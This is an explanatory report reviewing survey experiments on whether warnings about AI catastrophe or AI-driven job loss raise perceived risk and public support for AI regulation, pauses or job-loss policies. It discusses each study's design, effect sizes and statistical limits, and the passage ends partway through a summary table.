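# Why raising perceived AI risk does not always raise support for AI regulation: the evidence from experiments

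## What do these experiments measure, and what counts as a gap?

Researchers have begun to run experiments on how warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) change people's opinions. In the usual study, some people read a warning, such as that AI will destroy jobs or that it could escape human control. They then say how dangerous they think AI is and which government measures they would support. The warnings often make AI seem more dangerous, but they affect policy views less consistently. Support for a regulator, a tax or a temporary halt to development sometimes rises along with perceived danger, sometimes stays the same, and sometimes changes even when perceived danger does not.

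Groups that want stricter AI rules often try to show how bad things could get, and groups that want lighter rules often reply that the fears are overblown. Both strategies rest on the assumption that people who see more danger in AI will want more regulation. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a write-up of a master's dissertation at Oxford, gives some reason to doubt this ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). A frightening article raised perceived risk the most, but support for a regulator was higher among readers of a more hopeful article, though this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

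Elected officials also have a stake, because public preferences increasingly affect which rules they can credibly pursue, as Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) point out in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. For opinion researchers, the puzzle is older than AI, since it concerns whether citizens base their policy views on their beliefs about the world or on something else.

### How a survey experiment works

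A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to see different messages, or none, before they answer questions. Suppose a pollster recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns half to a treatment group, which reads a short article warning that AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon. The other half, the control group, reads nothing. Everyone then rates the danger from AI on a scale from 1 to 7 and says whether they would support a new agency to license AI systems. The average danger rating is 4.6 in the treatment group and 4.2 in the control group. Support for the agency is 62% in the treatment group and 60% in the control group.

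The coin toss matters because people who seek out articles about AI disasters differ from people who don't. They may be more anxious, better read or more suspicious of technology companies, and any of these could explain why they see more danger. When the article is assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. Any difference that then appears between them comes from the article or from chance. Researchers can therefore read differences between groups as effects "plus some random noise", as EGAP's methods guide for political scientists, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, puts it.

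A simple before-and-after survey has no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if AI development goes ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% over a talk and discussion. The event may well have caused the change, but we can't compare the audience with similar people who stayed away, and people who have just listened to a speaker can guess which answer the speaker would like. The starting figure of 50% also suggests an unusual audience.

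Researchers compare effects measured on different scales by converting them into standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely answers spread around their average. If danger ratings in the invented survey have an SD of 1.6 points, the rise of 0.4 points is 0.25 SD. For a short message, 0.1 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a large one.

Random assignment shows that the article as a whole made the difference, but not which part of it did. If the article had also quoted a popular senator in favour of the agency, support might have risen because of the senator. Respondents who tick "support" also don't have to act on it, and EGAP warns that effects found in a survey may not carry over outside it.

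### What "seeing more risk" can mean

A person who calls AI a serious risk may mean that harm is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, that the thought of it is upsetting, or that governments should deal with it before other problems. A person can hold one of these views without holding the others. For example, someone may think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and still rate it as the worst thing that could happen, or may expect AI to take millions of jobs without being upset by it.

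In this report, a risk belief is how likely or how severe a person says a harm from AI is when surveyed. Worry is how much the person says the harm troubles them. Priority is how the person ranks the harm against other problems. Priority can stay the same while risk belief rises, because someone who comes to see AI as more dangerous may still rank nuclear war first.

Psychologists divide risk perception more finely. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, used a scale that splits probability into the chance of encountering a hazard and the chance of suffering from it once it is present, and splits consequence into severity and feeling. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.66 between people's reasoned estimates of a risk, their emotions about it and their gut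 sense of being vulnerable. Squaring these correlations shows that any two of the three share about 8% to 44% of their variation, too little for one to substitute for another.

The same holds for judgements about AI. GovAI's *Appendix C*, from an American survey published in 2019, gives average ratings of the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest impact rating and one of the lowest likelihood ratings. Harm from AI ranked at or near the bottom on both.

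Survey questions about AI risk can mix up likelihood and impact. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, first asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They then realised that answers might blend the two, so they added separate questions about how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. Respondents rated existential harms as clearly less likely than immediate ones such as misinformation, but as about equal in impact.

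Question order can also affect the answers. In an experiment with 1,352 people, Meier and Song found that ratings of severity and feeling moved toward earlier answers about probability, while the probability answers stayed steady. This makes it risky to compare levels of "perceived risk" across studies. Comparisons within an experiment are less of a concern, because treatment and control groups normally get the questions in the same order.

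### What "supporting regulation" can mean

Policy questions vary at least as much. General demand for action is the view that government should do something about AI, with no measure named. Policy support is approval of a particular measure, such as a regulator, a tax, public spending, or a pause (a temporary halt to some kinds of AI development). An April 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities shows how much the answers depend on the question. The levels are out of date, but all six estimates come from the same 2,444 American adults.

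| Question | Estimated share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines? | 70% yes |
| Support for a pause on certain kinds of AI research | 51% |
| Worry in daily life about the negative effects of AI, a fair amount or more | 28% |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years | 22% |
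| AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

Campaigners could accurately quote the first line of the table as proof that the public is alarmed, and their opponents could accurately quote the last as proof that it isn't. A large majority in the poll favours a regulator, though few people expect extinction or worry much from day to day. Many supporters of regulation must therefore have other reasons, which a message that changes their estimate of extinction risk may not affect.

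Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Rethink Priorities found 51% support for the pause after telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter in favour and that others disagreed. The polling firm YouGov had found 58% to 61% support, and one version of its question mentioned more than a thousand signatories. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap of seven to ten points.

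The broadest questions are the hardest to interpret. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" and 64% of those who had seen no message said yes. The next screen offered nine measures to choose from. One was a tax on firms that use robots, and another was tax credits and subsidies for innovation, which would probably speed up automation. Someone who said yes could have had either in mind. The item on stronger AI regulation was about privacy, data collection and face recognition, so a respondent newly afraid of losing a job had no particular reason to choose it.

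Lundgren and Tallberg complain that most studies measure only general attitudes. They found strong agreement among respondents in seven countries that "AI requires regulation", then had the same people choose between paired regulatory proposals. Respondents favored proposals that put safety first over those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. Whether a proposal relied on government authority or self-regulation by companies had only about a quarter as much effect. So people can broadly agree that AI needs rules while having fairly weak views on who should make them.

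### The assumed chain and its four possible outcomes

Most of these experiments assume that a message changes a belief about risk, and that the changed belief then changes support for policy. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) describes a similar process in economics, in which information affects choices through beliefs and perceived constraints. The second step is often the weaker one, including on subjects far from AI. The paper cites an experiment in which accurate figures on income made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had grown, but left their policy preferences largely unchanged. It also cites an exception, in which evidence that low-skilled immigration does not harm the labour market raised optimism about its effects by 0.17 SD and support for such immigration by nearly as much, 0.14 SD.

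If risk belief and policy support both rise, the result is consistent with the chain but doesn't prove it. The article might instead have made readers angry at technology companies, and that anger might have raised both answers independently. Researchers use mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into routes, to try to tell these cases apart.

There is a gap in the plain sense when a warning raises people's belief in the risk but doesn't change their policy views. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang report this pattern for job loss. Their messages, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment but had no detectable effect on policy preferences, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

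A message can also change support for regulation without changing perceived risk, perhaps by persuading readers that a regulator would be effective. This may be the most useful of the four results for a campaigner, and a study that measured only perceived risk would miss it.

Sometimes reading an article about AI risk changes neither perceived risk nor support for regulation. Such a result can't show whether fear raises support, because the experiment didn't produce any extra fear. The article may have been too weak, or respondents may have skimmed it. EGAP describes another possibility, pretreatment, in which the control group has already met the same message in ordinary life. That is a real concern here, after years of headlines about AI and jobs.

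An experiment shows a convincing gap only if it raises people's belief in a risk without raising their support for a policy that addresses the same risk. Greater fear of extinction, for example, does not give people a reason to want job retraining, so catastrophe and job loss need to be analyzed separately.

### Why "no significant effect" does not mean "no effect"

The policy estimate also has to be precise. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the message had no effect. In the invented survey, support for the agency was two points higher in the treatment group. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about minus two points to plus six. The difference is not significant because the interval includes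 zero, but the interval also includes an increase of six points, which would be a large effect for one short article.

A standard significance test can provide evidence against the assumption of no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. An insignificant result may mean that the message had no effect, or that it had an effect the survey was too small to detect. It can also hide effects in opposite directions. For example, a forecast that AI will eliminate 10% of jobs may raise the fears of people who expected 2%, lower the fears of people who expected 30%, and leave the average unchanged.

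Whether an experiment detects an effect depends largely on its sample size. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 respondents per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that is about 7.5 percentage points. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, or 2.5 points, a study of that size would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in seven. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 6,300 people per group.

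Researchers can check whether an experiment is able to detect a change in opinion by including a message strong enough that it should cause one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms changes opinion, but one group reads a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe societal risks, to establish that a single reading session can shift views at all. If the packet shifts opinion and the subtle wording doesn't, the null result is less likely to be due to an insensitive experiment.

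The more direct remedy is an equivalence test. Researchers choose in advance the smallest effect they would care about, say five points, and test whether the data rule out an effect that large in either direction. The invented survey fails this test because its interval reaches six points. With 4,000 people in each group, the same two-point difference would have an interval from roughly zero to four, and the researchers could say with some confidence that any effect of the article on support for the agency was smaller than five points.

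## Do warnings of AI catastrophe raise support for regulation or a pause?

Few studies have compared people warned about an AI catastrophe with a control group and reported both how dangerous they thought AI was and whether they supported a specific policy. In the clearest example, the Oxford master's experiment with frightening and hopeful articles, all the warnings raised support for a regulator, and the most frightening one raised support for a pause the most. Most other studies of catastrophe warnings lack either the policy results or the control group.

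### The Oxford experiment

The author randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article. All three articles explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse them or they escape human control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article warned of them more gently and gave more attention to promising work on reducing them. The mixed article moved from fear to hope.

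All participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely an AI disaster was within five and ten years. The fear article raised ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Some of the clearest changes were at the ends of the scale. People who read the fear article were a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating, and 9% of them chose the highest, compared with 2% of the control group.

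The author also asked the question about an FDA-style regulator from Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll. All three groups that read an article supported such a regulator significantly more than the control group did. Support was highest among those who read the hope article, but not significantly higher than in the other two article groups.

The group sizes give a rough idea of how large these effects were. With about 300 people per group, a simple comparison of two groups is significant only if they differ by about 0.16 SD or more, so each article probably shifted average support for the regulator by at least that much in this sample. On a yes-or-no question that 70% of people answer yes, 0.16 SD is about seven percentage points, a respectable result for one article. The true effect may well be smaller, since small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

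The experiment's size also makes it hard to tell which article worked best. If readers of the hope article really were 0.1 SD more supportive of a regulator than readers of the fear article, an experiment this size would find a significant difference less than a quarter of the time. The results give little reason to think that the hope article raises support more than the fear article does, but they don't show that the two are equally effective.

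The results do show that support for the regulator did not closely follow beliefs about risk. If support depended only on how dangerous people thought AI was, readers of the fear article should have been the most supportive, but on average they weren't. The author explains this by perceived efficacy, meaning how well a person thinks a policy would work, and by how credible readers found the article. Both appeared to help the hope article, while fear, which also predicted support for the regulator, appeared to help the fear article. This explanation comes from a mediation analysis, which can't establish by itself that efficacy or credibility caused the support.

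Credibility also affected risk beliefs. Readers found the fear article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear it aroused. A campaigner who makes a warning more frightening may therefore lose some of the benefit by making it harder to believe.

The results for a six-month pause in some AI development better fit the idea that raising perceived risk raises support. The fear article, which had raised risk beliefs the most, also had the strongest effect on support for the pause. Support tended to be higher among people who felt more fearful and lower among those who felt more hopeful. A pause may appeal most to people who think nobody has the danger under control, so good news about safety work could weaken the case for stopping. The same news may strengthen the case for a regulator by suggesting that rules could achieve something. Support for a pause probably also had more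 room to grow. In the 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 25% of Americans opposed a pause and 20% were neutral, whereas 70% already favored regulation.

In the Oxford data, Republicans already saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. This compares different people, so it doesn't show how a given Republican's support would change if they became more worried. But it suggests that views about government can outweigh views about danger, which makes it harder to treat risk belief as the main driver of support for regulation.

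This is a single dissertation, and its author asked readers to treat it with caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose among statistical methods. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold produce about one false positive on average, even if there are no real effects. The author also wrote all the articles, with only one for each emotional tone, and they differed in more than tone.

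The three positive results on regulation are also not fully independent, because all three article groups were compared with the same control group of about 300 people. If that group happened to contain unusually many opponents of regulation, all three articles would have looked effective. The finding is encouraging for people who issue warnings, but it needs replication with a larger control group.

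### A milder warning and a larger sample

In May 2024 a team funded by Georgia State University surveyed a sample of 3,165 Americans matched to the census on characteristics such as age, education and region. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, another read a similar article on its benefits, and the control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The negative article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. It suggested, for example, that students might never learn to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers.

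These are mostly everyday harms, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about catastrophe warnings. It is still useful because its sample was much larger than the Oxford one and the team asked about both beliefs and regulation. The answers below are on seven-point scales, and each figure is a difference from the control group.

| Outcome | Article on dangers | Article on benefits |
|---|---|---|
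| AI will have a positive impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| It is important for the federal government to regulate AI development | +0.21 | no significant change |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications | +0.31 | no significant change |

The warning raised the perceived importance of regulation, but by only about a quarter as many points as it lowered people's expectations of AI. The team reported a p-value of 0.008 for the regulation result. That p-value and the group sizes imply that answers to the regulation question had an SD of roughly 1.8 points. The effect is therefore small but probably real, at about 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.20 SD).

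The benefits article made people more optimistic about AI without measurably reducing the importance they placed on regulation. This is a real gap between attitudes to AI and support for regulation, but in the opposite direction from the one campaigners worry about. Companies that respond to public fears by advertising AI's benefits may improve its image and still face the same demand for regulation.

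Both regulation results concern general demand for action, since the question named no measure.

There are also two problems with the data. First, the team removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, but the control group had no article, so its impatient members stayed in. This may partly explain why the control group ended up with 1,330 people and the article groups with 829 and 877. Patient readers may hold different views on regulation from other people, so despite random assignment, the groups compared could have differed even without the articles. Second, the published text gives exactly the same pair of effects, −0.67 and +0.24, for support for developing AI as for the balance of benefits and risks. This could be a coincidence, but it looks more like a copying error.

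An earlier paper, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), came closer to testing a catastrophe warning, but its warning was only one sentence long. Some Americans read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity." Support for developing AI was 55% in that group, 58% among people who read no such message, and 59% among people who read a sentence about social progress. Menacing pictures of AIs from films made no difference. A three-point drop after one sentence is hard to interpret, and opposing AI development is different from supporting a particular law.

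### The largest extinction experiments reported beliefs only

Hoes and Gilardi ran much larger tests of messages about extinction, with 10,800 people across three studies in the first half of 2024. Two studies used only American respondents, and the other was split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ more in content than in tone.

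The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with about 6% for the 0.25-point rise on the five-point scale. The rise on the ten-point scale was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

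Even the firmer results come from the question that the researchers suspected of mixing likelihood with impact, so they may not measure perceived probability alone. A participant could have come to think that AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity without thinking it more likely to do so.

The outcomes Hoes and Gilardi measured include support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign one and, in the second study, support for AI governance and policies. The article gives no results for any of these. The omission is understandable, because the article examines a different question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. But it means the article can't be cited as evidence that extinction warnings raise support for regulation, or that they fail to.

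If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms such as misinformation or biased algorithms, they could raise support for some rules while lowering it for others, and average support might not change. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such distraction. In the second study, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher. If extinction warnings do little to raise support for regulation, distraction is therefore a poor explanation.

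Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks are overstated or that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. None of the statements named a government policy, so this experiment also did not measure support for regulation. With about 28 people per reading, it could reliably detect only very large differences between readings, of around 0.75 SD or more.

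### Studies that asked people before and after

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023). Each of the ten surveys gave 50 people a news article or video about the danger from AI. The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

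Participants also listed the events they thought could wipe out humanity. Depending on the item they had seen, between 26% and 64% of them moved AI up their list or added it for the first time. We would expect people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction to name AI when asked about extinction, so without a control group we can't tell a lasting change of mind from a reminder. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel. A commenter on the study said the panel's American members lean liberal and educated.

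Georgiadis reported wide support for government involvement in regulating AI among people whose awareness had risen. Without knowing what the same people thought beforehand, we can't tell whether the warning raised their support. Most Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll favored regulation without seeing any warning, so these people may have favored it already.

The share who endorsed military involvement in AI development did not rise. Of the results in the catastrophe studies, this comes closest to a rise in risk belief with no policy response, but it is a weak example because someone who has just learned that AI could kill everyone has no obvious reason to want the military involved in developing it.

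In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, by contrast, support for regulation seems to have risen about as often as concern. After people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. *Effective AI Outreach*, another write-up of the pilot, puts the figures at 79% and 80% when smaller increases are included.

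These numbers are unreliable evidence of persuasion because participants were reporting how they thought their own opinions had changed. A person who already favored regulation may read a persuasive article, agree with it and report being "more supportive" without having changed their view. The question also makes the article's purpose obvious. The figures for concern and regulation might be nearly identical simply because people who liked the article ticked "more" both times.

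The policy side of the 2026 event at Harvard had a similar problem. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity, gave a talk and then joined a discussion in which the host raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a 20-point rise in the median risk estimate, which makes the event look very persuasive, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose ranges instead of exact percentages, so the median could jump a whole range when a few people in the middle changed their answers. 61% of respondents stayed in the same range.

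The survey asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96%, a net gain of about two people in a group of 89. Strong agreement started lower and rose from 73% to 85%. Because the survey named no policy, even a much larger rise would be weak evidence of support for a regulator or a pause.

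The average estimate rose by 12 points among attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject, and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts, though only two of them changed their answers. If the general public responds in the same way, warnings will have less effect as more people hear them, and an experiment run in 2023 or 2024 may overstate the effect the same article would have today.

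### Do catastrophe warnings "barely shift" policy views?

Some campaigners have concluded that warnings of extinction don't work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulating AI. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings, then rose in August 2025 after news stories linking chatbots to suicides. But searches measure curiosity rather than support. Polls suggest that most Americans support having an AI regulator, which they can do without ever searching for one.

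In their own test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages and chose which would most and least motivate them to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about existential risk ranked lowest overall, and those about jobs and children ranked highest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which most people would also call a catastrophic risk, ranked in the middle. These rankings don't show whether any message works, because one has to come last even if all of them do.

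The table sets out which studies could have found a gap between beliefs about catastrophe and support for policy.

| Study | Control group for the warning | Belief about AI catastrophe | Policy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford experiment | Yes | Rose | Support for a regulator and a pause rose |
| Georgia State experiment | Yes | Not reported; beliefs about everyday impacts worsened | Importance of federal regulation rose slightly |
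| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Rose | Asked, but no results in the article |
| Existential Risk Observatory | No | Rose | Wide support for regulation; no rise for military involvement |
| Wilson | No | Self-reported concern rose | Self-reported support for regulation rose |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | No | Rose | No named policy |

Only the Oxford experiment tested a warning about catastrophe against a control group and reported results for both beliefs and support for named policies. Its results contradict the claim that such warnings barely shift policy support. The Georgia State results fit the claim better, since beliefs changed a lot and views on regulation changed little, but that warning was mostly about everyday harms. None of these studies clearly shows a catastrophe warning raising fear of AI without changing support for a relevant policy.

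A weaker claim is more plausible: the most alarming warning does not always win the most support. But this claim depends heavily on one small experiment, in which the hope article won more support than the fear article, and that difference could be due to chance. The claim also doesn't seem to hold when the policy is a pause.

Getting better evidence may not require a new survey. Hoes and Gilardi's second study had 3,000 participants, or about 750 in each of its four groups, enough to detect an effect on policy support of around 0.15 standard deviations. They have deposited their data in a public archive. If it includes the policy answers, another researcher could estimate how the extinction headlines affected support for AI governance.

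## Do warnings that AI will take jobs raise support for policies against job loss?

The gap between perceived risk and support for policy is easier to find in experiments on job loss than in experiments on catastrophe. Several research teams have compared the beliefs and views on specific policies of people who read about automation with those of people who didn't. In the main American studies, the readers were more worried about jobs or more convinced of the threat, but on average no more supportive of policies to deal with it.

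### The theory that people at risk want insurance

Political scientists had good reason to expect that warnings about AI would raise support for these policies. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021) describe what they call the standard theory, which holds that workers who are more likely to lose their jobs want more generous government support because it insures them against losing income. Researchers developed the theory for older threats, such as the decline of manufacturing, and later applied it to automation.

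A simple version shows what the theory needs. Suppose a tax on wages pays for unemployment benefits, and a worker has to choose the tax rate. The worker earns a wage *w* and thinks there is a probability *p* of losing the job. With a tax rate *t* and a benefit *b*, the worker's expected wellbeing is

(1 − *p*) × ln(*w*(1 − *t*)) + *p* × ln(*b*)

The logarithm (ln) reflects the assumption that an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less. If a share *q* of all workers is unemployed and everyone earns the same wage, the tax can pay for a benefit of *b* = *tw*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The worker's best choice is then *t* = *p*, so someone who sees a 4% chance of losing their job wants a 4% tax, and someone who sees an 8% chance wants 8%.

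The national unemployment rate, *q*, doesn't affect this choice. If an article convinces our worker that 8% of Americans will lose their jobs, but the worker still sees a personal risk of 4%, the ideal tax stays at 4%. This exact result depends on the logarithm. A more cautious worker would want a somewhat higher tax when unemployment rose, because the revenue would be split among more people, and a generous worker might want one to help others. But people want insurance mainly to protect themselves, so to raise support, a warning has to make them feel that their own income is at risk.

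Some comparisons between workers fit the theory. Gallego and colleagues cite research in which people with more routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more likely to want the government to reduce inequality. Such comparisons can't show that the risk of automation caused these opinions, even when researchers adjust for income and education. Years in an insecure job may also affect someone's politics in ways that reading a short article can't.

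### Zhang's three experiments

The finding that warnings about automation don't change policy views goes back to Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines*, which circulated in 2019 and appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics in 2022. Zhang asked why many Americans blamed immigration and trade for job losses when automation was likely to destroy far more jobs in the coming years. If people were mistaken about the cause, correcting the mistake might make them less hostile to immigrants and imports, and more supportive of programs to prepare workers for automation.

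In three studies, Zhang told people about the jobs that automation could eliminate and presented evidence that automation was a much bigger threat than immigration or trade. Contrary to expectations, this didn't reduce opposition to globalization or raise support for policies to prepare workers, according to Zhang's summary for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

This result shows a gap between perceived risk and policy support only if the information changed what people believed about automation. According to a research review in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), Zhang's information corrected people's views of how much automation threatens American jobs but didn't change their preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people "didn't shift their beliefs," but that phrase refers to their views on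 immigration and trade.

Zhang told Axios that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people support Donald Trump. The experiments are only weak evidence for that. New information about automation didn't change people's views on immigration, but they may have formed those views over years of economic insecurity and kept them when they learned about another threat.

The experiments also don't decisively test the insurance theory, because Zhang changed respondents' beliefs about American jobs in general. A respondent could accept that automation threatens millions of jobs but assume that their own is safe, and so have no selfish reason to want more insurance.

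### Other people's jobs

Colombe Ladreit's experiment was a better test of this because respondents answered separate questions about American jobs and their own occupation. In August and September 2022, Ladreit surveyed 2,977 Americans, chosen to match the population on characteristics such as age, income and region. Everyone read a short article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workers. The control group read a version that gave no reason for the layoffs, while the treatment group read that machines would replace the workers. A third group read the automation version after learning that the World Bank had ranked the US government among the most effective in the world.

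Respondents then rated six policies: retraining workers, giving them financial assistance, taxing companies more, regulating companies more, raising tariffs, and restricting immigration. On average, learning that machines had caused the layoffs didn't change support for these policies. It made respondents more anxious about automation's effect on American jobs, but not on their own occupations.

We would expect this result if the insurance theory were right about people's motives but the warning didn't make them feel personally at risk. Ladreit found a second possible reason. People didn't think automation was especially unfair to workers, and those who read about it were more likely to think the company was justified.

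Both versions of the article in Ladreit's experiment described mass layoffs, so it measured the effect of blaming machines for job losses, but not the effect of reading about job losses. Reading about layoffs may itself have raised support for helping workers in both groups. About 75% of respondents supported retraining and financial assistance, which left limited room for a further rise.

Another study in Ladreit's review gives some support to the idea that personal experience matters. Jeffrey and Matakos (2021) told people about the risk that automation would increase inequality. This had little effect on support for redistribution overall, but it seemed to change the views of people who had recently suffered a setback at work. Subgroup results like this are often due to chance, though the theory would predict this one.

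### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read a forecast of "transformative AI." In each forecast, experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecasts differed in the date they gave, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060.

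The dates are based on construal level theory, a psychological theory that events tend to feel more concrete when they seem closer in time. A forecast for 2026 might therefore cause more alarm than one for 2060. GovAI's *Trend across time* describes an earlier American survey that also varied the horizon, asking whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated within 10, 20 or 50 years. On average, Americans already disagreed that they would.

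After reading, Menon and Zhang's respondents estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies. According to UC Merced's summary, shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

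UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), calls the increase in concern "modest" without giving a figure, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. If the four groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between everyone who read a forecast and the control group would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09 SD. The increase in concern was therefore probably at least 0.09 SD, and any observed change in policy support was probably smaller, although the true change in support could be somewhat larger.

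The forecasts also mainly increased people's worry and, according to the release, didn't meaningfully change their views on when job losses would happen. The 2024 experiment therefore mostly shows a gap between worry and policy support. Zhang's earlier experiments are better evidence that such a gap exists for belief in the risk.

### Did only the most distant forecast cause worry?

According to the press release, only the forecast for 2060, the least urgent of the three, significantly raised worry about job loss. But the release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. The paper's abstract says only that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern, so it doesn't support a simple effect of urgency or a special effect of the 2060 forecast.

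Even if the 2060 forecast was the only one with a significant effect, it may not have worked better than the others. With about 610 people per group, a forecast would have to raise worry by roughly 0.11 SD for its effect to be significant. Suppose the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 SD and the 2026 forecast raised it by 0.08 SD. Only the first effect would be significant, but the difference between them would be 0.05 SD, which could easily be due to chance. To show that the 2060 forecast worked better, Menon and Zhang would need to compare it directly with the other forecasts. The release reports that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people who read about distant ones, but it doesn't report that they were significantly less alarmed.

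Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible. This is plausible, since a claim that AI would replace nurses and teachers within two years was easy to dismiss in 2024. However, they acknowledge that the experiment didn't test this. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) also provides some evidence against the explanation. In its survey, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can, was only two years away. People who expected it that soon had little reason to find the 2026 forecast absurd, although they may have thought employers would take much longer to replace anyone.

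The 2060 result is also hard to explain as fear for one's own income. An American who was 30 at the time of the survey will be 66 in 2060, so most adults could expect to be retired or close to it by then. The insurance theory therefore gives them little reason to want a larger safety net for themselves. If the forecast worried them, they may have been thinking about their children or the country.

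The average effect of the 2060 forecast may also combine opposite reactions, since the forecast could reassure someone who expected AI to take their job by 2027. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a similar pattern in the United States and Germany. Giving people scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labor market reduced concern overall, but it raised demand for policy among some people and lowered it among others, depending on their prior beliefs.

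### Where the chain breaks

The three American studies support different conclusions about why warnings didn't increase support for policy.

| Study | What the warning changed | What did not change | Where the insurance theory may have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Belief that automation threatens American jobs | Views on redistribution, retraining, immigration and trade | Between believing in the national threat and wanting protection |
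| Ladreit | Anxiety about American jobs | Perceived threat to one's own occupation; average support for six policies | Before people felt personally at risk |
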